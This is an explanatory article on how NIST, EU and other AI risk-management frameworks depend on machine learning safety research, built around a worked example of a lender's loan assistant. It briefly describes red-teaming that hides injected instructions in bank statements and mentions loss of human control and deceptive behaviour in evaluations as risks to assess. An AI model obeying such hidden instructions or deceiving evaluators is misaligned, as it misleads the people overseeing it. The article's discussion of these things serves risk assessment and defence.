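# How government AI risk-management frameworks rely on machine learning safety research

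## What these frameworks are and what research they draw on

An AI risk-management framework is a document that sets out steps for identifying, measuring, reducing and monitoring the risks of an organisation's AI systems. Governments, and the agencies and standards bodies that work with them, publish these frameworks. Some are voluntary and some are legally binding, but most describe a result the organisation should reach and let it choose the technical method. For many of those results, the method has to come from machine learning safety research, the technical study of whether AI systems behave reliably and resist attack, whether people can understand how they work, and how to test them for dangerous behaviour.

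The best-known American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its one-line item MEASURE 2.7 requires that "AI system security and resilience" be "evaluated and documented". NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or changes in its surroundings, and secure if its protections against unauthorised access keep it confidential, intact and available. The common threats NIST lists include adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to cause a mistake), data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from) and theft of the model itself.

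Suppose a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays wants to follow this instruction. It needs to know which attacks someone could realistically mount, how to reproduce them in a test, and how far accuracy may fall before the system counts as insecure. It also needs to know whether a system that withstands known attacks is likely to withstand new ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, lists attacks the company can consider. The AI RMF sets no pass mark for accuracy under attack, so the company has to choose its own. Researchers have no general way to predict whether a system will withstand new attacks.

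### Risk and the risk-management cycle

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. In the simplest version the two are multiplied:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

If risk is probability multiplied by damage, a fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of damage carries the same risk as a fault with a 1 in 10 chance of causing $100,000 of damage, which is $10,000 a year. The official definition makes risk a function of the two quantities but doesn't specify how to combine them, so an organisation may give extra weight to rare catastrophes. Both definitions require an estimate of the probability, which is often unavailable for AI systems.

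Organisations usually manage risk in a cycle of five steps. The general vocabulary for these steps comes from ISO 31000, an International Organization for Standardization standard for organisations of any kind. The X-ray company would first identify ways its product could do harm, such as missing a tumour in images from an unfamiliar scanner. It would analyse each one by estimating its probability and severity, then evaluate it by comparing the estimate with a risk acceptance criterion, the organisation's rule for deciding when a remaining risk is low enough. If the risk is too high, the company would treat it. It might retrain the model on images from more scanners, or stop selling the product for that use. It would then monitor the product in hospitals and repeat the cycle when something changes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) traces a line from ISO 31000 through ISO/IEC 23894,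 which adapts it for AI, to the AI RMF.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the online edition of its framework's chapter on risk, NIST recommends that providers document residual risk, partly so that users know what they are exposed to. Where a risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST advises halting development and deployment safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

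Product safety has its own, stricter form of the cycle. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes it. Here a product is safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. The results have been very good in some industries. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day could expect to wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident.

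Two of the steps the National Academies list for such products matter a good deal for AI. After analysing the hazards, engineers write safety requirements for the system, including its hardware and software, and they later verify that the finished product meets them. AI frameworks have adopted this cycle, but the requirements are hard to write for machine learning systems.

It is also difficult to set a tolerable level of risk. Aviation regulators, manufacturers and the public have had decades to decide how much risk they will accept. NIST leaves the choice to each organisation, subject to existing laws and sector rules, and concedes that where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk-management framework may be "not yet readily applicable".

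### Who issues the frameworks and what force they have

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. It sorts an organisation's work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a companion profile on generative AI from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and states that the agency is revising version 1.0. Part of the revision stems from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that US agencies began writing "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in the autumn of 2026 under an executive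 order, though some still use the older term.

A voluntary framework can still have legal weight. Colorado's original AI law recognised the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, which a company could use to avoid liability. Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is binding. It prohibits some uses of AI and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must run a risk-management system and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They can follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, and be presumed to comply with the law. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Dhiman, amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August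 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025 and can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025.

The Act also sorts risks differently from the AI RMF. A system's category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list in the law, and no one has to measure the probability of harm. Critics object that a list can misjudge the danger of a particular system. Once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider has to measure its accuracy and robustness to show that they are sufficient.

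Elsewhere the frameworks are mostly guidance:

- **United Kingdom.** A government white paper of March 2023 set out five principles and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors, without a new statute.
- **China.** The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Binding force comes from separate regulations, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI services.
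- **Singapore.** The Infocomm Media Development Authority issues voluntary model frameworks, among them one for generative AI (2024) and one for AI agents (January 2026).
- **Japan.** Two ministries issued the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and have updated them since. Japan's AI Safety Institute also hosts a translation of the American framework, NIST's *AI リスクマネジメントフレームワーク* (2024).

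### Why learned systems are hard to specify

Engineers who build an ordinary braking controller start from a document, which might require the brakes to engage within a tenth of a second of a signal. They can trace that requirement to particular lines of code and to a test of whether the code complies.

Developers build a machine learning component by collecting examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them, and running a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody writes down what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, and it is not clear how anyone could. In their summary, the National Academies describe the set of training examples as the learned component's specification, in place of the written functional specification that an ordinary component has.

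Training examples are a poor substitute for a written specification, because no collection of examples covers every input. Developers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get a response between their labels, which is not always true. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. A written specification would have excluded snow as evidence, since everyone knows it is not part of a bear, but the training examples did not, presumably because snow predicted the right label in them.

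Such errors often appear only when the surroundings change. The National Academies report that models that diagnose pneumonia do badly on data from hospitals that didn't supply their training images. They also cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's vision software switched between classifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the car braked late.

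Without a specification, a system has to be checked by testing. Researchers can prove that some models resist certain narrow attacks, such as changes to an image that stay below a fixed size, but the proofs do not extend to large networks. The National Academies report that the best image classifier they cite correctly labels 97.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, and that safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's 3% error rate is thirty million times the required rate, though the comparison is rough because one figure describes a component tested on a set of photographs and the other describes a whole system.

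More testing will not close a gap of that size. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5% when *p* is one in a billion. That takes about 3/*p* trials, or three billion. The result holds only if the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

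It is still possible to build safe products. Engineers can add radar for when the camera fails, or a monitor that hands over control when the model is uncertain. They can also write a requirement for the whole car ("do not hit people"), though they cannot write one for its vision model. To link the car's requirement to the model, they need to know how often the model errs and under what conditions. The design documents do not contain that information, so engineers have to find it by experiment.

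The committee looked at cars, medical robots and power grids, but not chatbots. The problem is probably worse for chatbots, since a general-purpose model has no single task against which to judge it. NIST's list of new AI risks includes the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail and the inability to document AI work to the standard of ordinary software, except in the simplest cases. Models have improved a great deal since the end of 2024, the period the committee describes, but making them more accurate does not provide a specification for them.

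### The research behind the demands

Four bodies of research aim to supply the missing evidence. Measurement and benchmark research develops ways to score AI systems on fixed sets of tasks and examines how well the scores reflect behaviour in use. Robustness research studies whether a system still works correctly when its inputs change or an attacker chooses them. Interpretability research aims to explain a model's outputs, often by examining its internal computations. Dangerous-capability research tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else do so, for instance by breaking into computer networks.

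The National Academies' research agenda lists work still to be done, including better benchmark data sets, ways to verify larger networks, explanations that work at scale, and methods to stop models from learning accidental patterns. The committee adds that general performance metrics are usually not enough to judge safety. The agenda does not cover dangerous capabilities because the committee studied only physical systems.

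Official demands have sometimes come before the methods to meet them. In January 2023, NIST made evaluation one of the main duties in its framework. In August 2026, it was still inviting comments on a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

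## What the NIST framework asks organisations to measure

The AI RMF is mostly a list of results that an organisation should be able to show. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts them into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. Organisations may choose the items that suit their resources and take them in almost any order, as NIST does not intend the list as a checklist. However, NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and Map before measuring anything.

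Suppose a lender wants to give its loan officers an assistant built on a large language model, a model trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. It buys access to the model from another company. The assistant will summarise an applicant's payslips and bank statements and recommend approving or refusing the loan, but a loan officer will make the decision.

### The four functions

The Govern function covers the whole organisation. The lender starts from the laws that apply to it and the amount of risk its executives will accept. It lists its AI systems and who is responsible for each, writes policies for testing and for handling incidents, and plans for what to do if a supplier's model fails.

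Map deals with one system in its setting. The lender's team writes down what the assistant is for, who will use it, which parts come from suppliers, the likely limits of the model's knowledge and how officers will oversee it. The team also records the lender's risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) and the likelihood and size of each expected impact (MAP 5.1). It can estimate the likelihoods from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. If the lender has never used such an assistant, many of these figures will be guesses. The team then has a list of risks and enough information for a first decision on whether to go ahead.

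In Measure, the lender works through that list, starting with the most serious risks. It chooses metrics, tests the assistant before deployment and keeps testing it in use. The record should include the test sets, the metrics, the results with their uncertainty, and any risks the lender did not measure.

Under Manage, the lender uses the results to determine whether the assistant does its job and whether deployment should proceed (MANAGE 1.1). It chooses a response to each serious risk and documents the risk that remains. It also writes plans for monitoring the assistant, switching it off if its results go wrong, and telling the people affected about errors. The lender then uses what it learns in operation to update its work under Map and Measure.

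### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

Most of the technical demands are in the second category of Measure, which concerns what NIST calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI. There are seven:

- Valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system does its intended job, and it goes on doing so without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
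- Secure and resilient: the system keeps out unauthorised users and withstands unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output (explainability) and what the output means for them (interpretability).
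- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation has addressed discrimination, including bias that nobody intended.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI. This makes sense because a private or well-explained system is of little use if its answers are wrong. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. According to NIST, analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. The framework therefore has no formula for combining the seven characteristics into one score.

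### The methods behind the technical items

NIST also publishes a Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory. The table lists six of the subcategories with the research methods they depend on, and draws on the Playbook's *Measure* chapter.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should show | Research method it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.5, validity and reliability | The system is valid and reliable, and the record states where its results may not carry over | Experiments on whether a test measures the property it is said to measure (construct validity) and whether results hold outside the test |
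| MEASURE 2.6, safety | The system is safe, its remaining risk is within tolerance, and it can fail safely | Simulation, stress tests and deliberate disruption, with a way to estimate how often rare failures occur |
| MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | The organisation has evaluated and documented both | Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and measures such as the time they need to get past a defence |
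| MEASURE 2.9, explanation | The organisation has explained, validated and documented the model, and interprets its output in context | Models simple enough to read directly, or explanations produced afterwards, with tests of whether they match what the model does |
| MEASURE 2.10, privacy | The organisation has examined and documented the privacy risk | Measures of how easily someone could pick out a person in the data, and mathematical limits on what published data reveal |
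| MEASURE 2.11, fairness and bias | The organisation has evaluated both and documented the results | Comparison of outcomes and error rates across groups of people |

The six items differ in strength. NIST asks that validity and safety be "demonstrated". For security, privacy and bias, organisations need only evaluate or examine the matter and record their findings. An organisation that attacks its own system, breaks in easily and records the fact has done what MEASURE 2.7 describes. It would still fall short of MEASURE 2.6 if the weakness made the system unsafe, but the organisation sets the risk tolerance for that item itself.

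The framework uses stricter wording for some of the things that are hardest to establish, such as how rarely a system fails. NIST seems aware that the metrics may be poor, since MEASURE 2.13 has organisations evaluate how well their metrics and testing processes work.

### When measurement fails

The first part of the framework explains why AI risks are hard to measure. NIST names seven difficulties, and the lender would face all of them. Its supplier may not reveal how it tested the model. New risks may emerge after deployment. Experts don't agree on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. Results can change between early and later stages of development, and between laboratory tests and real lending decisions. The model's workings are opaque. Finally, the lender needs a human baseline, such as the rate at which its officers misread payslips, and it may never have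 measured that.

NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, so an empty line in the lender's record is not evidence that the system is safe.

Two subcategories address such gaps. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should properly document the risks and characteristics that they "will not – or cannot –" measure, and in the Playbook NIST suggests adding a justification. This covers tests that nobody knows how to run as well as tests that the organisation would rather not pay for. Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations consider ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or for which metrics do not yet exist. The suggestions include procedures for challenging faulty outputs, rewards for people who report faults (bug bounties), and regular contact with the people affected.

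These are sensible ways to learn about problems, but they do not replace a measurement. The Playbook also suggests determining how often a hard-to-measure risk occurs, and how severe it is, before deciding whether to proceed with the next version of a system. The lender can't get that rate from complaints, because an applicant who never learns that the assistant misread a payslip has no reason to complain.

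Once the lender has recorded a gap, it may deploy the assistant, as no item in the framework requires it to wait until researchers have a method. NIST lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk under MANAGE 1.3: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The lender could have an officer check every figure, buy insurance, restrict the assistant to small loans, or accept the risk and document it under MANAGE 1.4.

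NIST advises organisations to halt when a risk is unacceptable, and gives three examples: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. An organisation can often see the first two, but to know that a catastrophic risk is present, it may need the same assessment that it has recorded as missing. Documenting an unmeasured safety risk under MEASURE 1.1 is also in some tension with demonstrating safety under MEASURE 2.6, and the framework has no rule for which should prevail.

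### The Generative AI Profile

The AI RMF came out when chatbots had just become widely used, and its text is general enough to cover almost any kind of AI. A profile applies it to a particular sector or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, applies the framework to models that generate text, images, sound and video. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required this profile. The next administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but as Dhiman notes, the voluntary guidance remains in use.

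The Profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST suggests one way to group them, though some belong in more than one group:

- Failures of the model or its components: confabulation (false statements presented with confidence), dangerous, violent or hateful content, harmful bias or homogenisation, and problems with third-party components.
- Misuse and poor interaction: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, weakened information security, damage to information integrity (such as disinformation), obscene or abusive content, and unsuitable arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance.
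- Effects on society more widely: leaks of private data, environmental impacts and infringement of intellectual property.

The Profile suggests more than 200 actions for these risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each action has a code that identifies its subcategory. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under MEASURE 2.7, and it recommends red-teaming against prompt injection, among other things. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

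The Profile's coverage is uneven. The public working group behind it concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how people or programs have altered it. Four of the nine actions under MEASURE 2.7 refer to provenance, which matters little to a lender worried about hidden instructions in a bank statement. NIST also restricted the Profile to risks with empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Some of its evidence is now old. The studies it cites on biological attacks tested models from 2024 or earlier and found that they gave little help beyond what a search engine offered.

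Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that NIST's catalogue for ordinary cybersecurity lists about 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families, and that AI had no equivalent. The Profile, which followed nine months later, only partly fills that gap, because many of its actions do not specify a method. Under MS-2.3-002, for example, organisations should evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with "empirically validated methods", but the entry does not identify any.

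The Profile acknowledges the limits of measurement more openly than the original framework does. NIST says risks are hard to estimate partly because of the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". Several of the Profile's recommended actions reflect this. MS-1.1-009 asks organisations to explain why they cannot measure a given risk, for instance because the technology does not exist or costs too much. MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating a model's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. The most demanding is MS-2.13-001, which recommends building a measurement error model for every pre-deployment metric to demonstrate construct validity. Such a model describes how far, and in which direction, a score is likely to differ from the property the organisation wants to measure, and building one for each metric takes substantial research.

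### The lender follows the Measure steps

Under MEASURE 1.1, the lender selects four risks to measure: false statements in the summaries, hidden instructions in the documents, leaks of personal data, and unequal treatment of applicants. The lender must also be able to explain the assistant's recommendations.

The first test needs only standard statistics. The lender assembles 2,000 past applications in the formats its customers use, has experts read them, and compares their readings with the assistant's (MEASURE 2.1 and 2.3). If the assistant misstates the applicant's income in 40 cases, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%.

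The recommendations are harder to test. The lender knows whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it will never know whether those it refused would have done so. If the lender scores the assistant against its officers' past decisions, it measures how often the assistant agrees with the officers, including when they were wrong. This is a problem of construct validity, so MEASURE 2.5 is the first step at which the lender cannot simply apply an established method. It can run a limited trial or use data from other lenders, but both require assumptions that it has to defend.

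Once the assistant is in use, experts can't check every summary, so the lender has a second model flag likely errors. Suppose earlier checks showed that this second model catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If it flags 5% of all summaries, the true share of faulty ones, *f*, satisfies

0.05 = 0.80*f* + 0.02(1 − *f*)

which gives *f* ≈ 3.8%. This is a small measurement error model of the kind the Profile recommends. The correction holds only while the checker's own error rates stay the same, and a new type of document or an update to either model could change them.

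For safety (MEASURE 2.6), the lender feeds the assistant unreadable scans and unusual forms of income, and checks that it passes such cases to an officer. For security (MEASURE 2.7), it hires testers to hide instructions in bank statements. The testers succeed three times in a week, the lender fixes the weaknesses, and a second week of attacks fails. The lender has no accepted way to turn one week of failed attacks by these testers into a probability that a determined fraudster will also fail.

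MEASURE 2.9, on explanation, is the hardest to satisfy. When a lender refuses someone credit, US law entitles that person to the specific reasons. The assistant can easily write a plausible reason, but it may not be what produced the recommendation. In the Playbook, NIST warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems and recommends testing their fidelity. One of the Profile's methods is to change one detail in the input and see whether the output changes. If the lender raises an applicant's stated income by $5,000 and the recommendation switches to approval, income mattered in that case. The test does not establish that income was the main reason, or that the assistant's written explanation is accurate. Researchers have not agreed on a test that would establish this for a large language model.

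The lender can redesign the system to avoid the problem. NIST suggests using inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and simple linear models, where possible. The language model could extract the figures from the documents, and a short scoring formula could produce the recommendation. The lender could then find the reasons for a refusal in the formula, and would only need to show that the extracted figures are right.

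The privacy risk examined under MEASURE 2.10 depends partly on the assistant's design. If the assistant sees one application at a time and isn't trained on applicants' data, it has little opportunity to leak one customer's details to another. The lender would still have to examine its own logs and how the supplier handles the data.

Fairness metrics (MEASURE 2.11) are easy to calculate, but the lender has to decide which one matters. NIST names several, including demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, and equalised odds, which requires equal error rates. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay and 60% in another. A perfectly accurate assistant would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. It would satisfy equalised odds because it makes no errors in either group, but it would fail demographic parity because the approval rates differ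 by 20 percentage points. It could equalise those rates only by refusing some people who would repay or approving some who would not. The lender cannot settle which metric to prefer by running more experiments, though the law may narrow the choice.

### How state laws give the framework weight

As enacted, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the act refers to the latest version, NIST can revise the Profile and so change what a company relying on it must do to qualify for the defence.

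California's SB 53, also from 2025, takes a looser approach. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. It does not name the AI RMF, though a developer could cite it.

According to Dhiman, the affirmative defence in Colorado's original act could also rest on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Lawmakers repealed that act two years after passing it, so the legal value of following a framework can change quickly.

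It is unclear what a court applying such a defence would count as substantial compliance, because NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories and sets no pass marks. The court would probably rely heavily on the written record. If the lender had documented that it could not verify the assistant's explanations, the note might help to show that it took care, or it might show that it knew about the problem and deployed the assistant anyway.

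### Thresholds and the decision to deploy

The most common complaint about the AI RMF is that an organisation can follow all of it and still not know whether its system is safe enough. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that the framework specifies no thresholds, decision rules or outcomes, and contrasts it with aviation, where an airline needs a certificate of airworthiness before flying an aircraft.

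NIST deliberately left thresholds out because it considers the acceptable level of risk to depend heavily on the application and to change over time as systems, policies and norms change. A single threshold could hardly suit both a medical robot and a video-compression program. From the start, NIST also wanted the framework to be voluntary, non-prescriptive and usable in any sector and under any legal regime. NIST is also a standards agency and does not license products.

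This is a good reason to leave thresholds out of a general document, but a weaker one for a single class of systems, where a regulator could set a specific limit. MANAGE 1.1 does call for a decision about deployment, and NIST advises stopping when risks are unacceptable, but the organisation makes that decision by its own standard.

Saparning proposes replacing this with a formal rule. An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A regulator would approve it only if the lowest of the five scores reached a threshold set for that jurisdiction and use. This works only if a high risk score means low risk, but the paper does not define it that way. The rule also relies on standardised tests to produce the scores, and no such tests exist for several of the five qualities.

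*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower proposal for highly capable AI that could endanger society at large. Regulators would set a risk limit for each type of catastrophe, and developers would have to present evidence that they stay below it. As an illustration, the paper suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons. The proposal follows nuclear power regulation, which requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

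Reactor engineers can build such an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable data on how their models fail, so a figure like 1 in 100,000 would rest largely on judgement. A threshold would still change what happens when a developer cannot measure a risk. The AI RMF allows the developer to document the gap and deploy, whereas the rule that Wasil and colleagues propose would block deployment because the developer had failed to make its case. That rule would probably be too strict for the lender's assistant, since officers can catch many errors and the lender can correct a wrong refusal. It is easier to justify for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

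## How European law relies on the state of the art

In the United States, a lender can deploy a loan assistant after recording that nobody knows how to verify its explanations. In the European Union, the same assistant would fall under binding rules, because the AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A lender that builds such a system for its own use and under its own name is its provider, and providers have most of the duties under the Act.

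The Act gives little technical detail about those duties. Neither Article 9, on risk management, nor Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, sets a numerical threshold or specifies a test. Article 8 requires providers to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, roughly the best methods the field accepts at the time. Article 55 has a similar clause on evaluating the most capable general-purpose models.

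Legislators left the technical questions to harmonised standards for high-risk systems and to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. The law states "essential requirements", and European standards supply the technical details. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it has five steps:

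1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It first did so in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the standards. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft or vote.
3. Each draft goes to a public Enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment. The national members then normally hold a Formal Vote.
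4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that a system does not conform. A provider may comply without following the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance itself. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

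Safety research enters this procedure mainly at the second step, when the committee decides which methods are settled enough to include in the standard. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. However, it can refuse to cite a standard. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation.

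Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the draft AI standards in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with the standards' structure, scope and fit with one another.

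### The draft standard on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, went out for Enquiry in May 2026 and may still change. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike many management standards, it excludes risks to the organisation itself. The Commission had already rejected the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

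The draft follows product safety practice and takes some of its vocabulary from medical device standards. A provider starts with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or not. It then identifies hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and the harms that could follow. For the lender, one hazard might be that the assistant misreads payslips in unfamiliar formats. In the risk scenario, an applicant submits a foreign payslip and the assistant understates the income. The hazardous situation arises when an officer is about to make a decision based on the wrong figure. The harm is a wrongful refusal, and if such refusals mostly affect people who have worked abroad, they may also be discrimination.

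Next, the provider estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Suppose the assistant misstates income in 2% of applications, officers miss half of these errors, and one missed error in five leads to a wrongful refusal. The probability of harm is then

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002

or two wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications. The lender can get the 2% from a test on past applications. The other two figures describe how officers behave when they work with the assistant, and a test of the model alone cannot supply them. Severity is harder still, because there is no common unit for an interference with a fundamental right. CEN-CENELEC devote an annex to such rights, including how to set acceptability criteria for them.

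The provider compares each estimate with its criteria and tests the system under a written plan, which may include a temporary trial in real conditions. If a risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it, following a hierarchy of controls set out in Article 9 of the Act. It must first remove or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against what remains, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. The lender could change the design by replacing the assistant's recommendation with a simple scoring formula. It could add a safeguard, such as an automatic check that sends unfamiliar payslips to a specialist. A warning to officers comes last because it works only if they remember it.

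After verifying that the controls work, the provider evaluates the residual risk from each hazard and then the overall residual risk, which matters because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent ways to cause harm, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one harm is about 2%. Once the system is in use, the provider collects information about it and acts on what it learns.

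Under the draft's scope, providers must establish objective criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One lender could set a measurable limit of one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications, and another could set a limit of ten. If both estimated a rate of two per 1,000, the first would have to improve its assistant, while the second could deploy it.

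CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Such data can show how often an assistant causes wrongful refusals and whether officers working alone cause more, but not how many wrongful refusals applicants should have to put up with. The provider has to judge that, within its management's policy on acceptability and with the state of the art in mind.

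As with the AI RMF, no single level of acceptable risk would suit every use the document covers. EN ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer set acceptable levels. But device manufacturers usually have clinical data and long incident records to draw on, and outside bodies review their riskier products. By contrast, most providers of the AI systems on the Act's list will assess their own conformity.

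If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, an authority that doubts the lender's assistant would have to show that the assistant does not conform to the standard, even though the standard let the lender choose the decisive number. The authority could still argue that the number was unreasonable or the testing poor, but its task would be easier if the standard at least set levels for particular uses.

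The draft also fits the Commission's checklist badly. It allows a free choice of acceptable risk, which seems to leave the room for arbitrary choices that the checklist rules out. It also has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, although requirements are supposed to concern the product. Part of this conflict comes from the Act itself, which requires a risk-management system and therefore regulates how a company works.

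### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that signs the Code makes ten commitments under this chapter, and the central ones follow the risk-management cycle.

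The company first identifies the systemic risks that its model could create. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The company then analyses each risk. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature and incident data, and evaluates the model itself. The rules for these evaluations also cover elicitation and deceptive behaviour in tests. The company models how the model's abilities could lead to harm, estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and keeps monitoring after release. It may give the estimate as a number, rate the risk in words such as "moderate", or place it in a grid of likelihood and impact.

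To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The company has to explain why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in its assessment, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who can use the model, or withhold it. Separate security measures protect the model from theft.

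This is stricter than the AI RMF, which allows an organisation to document an unmeasured risk and deploy. A signatory has to determine that the risk is acceptable. But the signatory sets the tiers and the margin, as the lender does under the draft standard, and the Code gives no maximum probability for any of the four risks.

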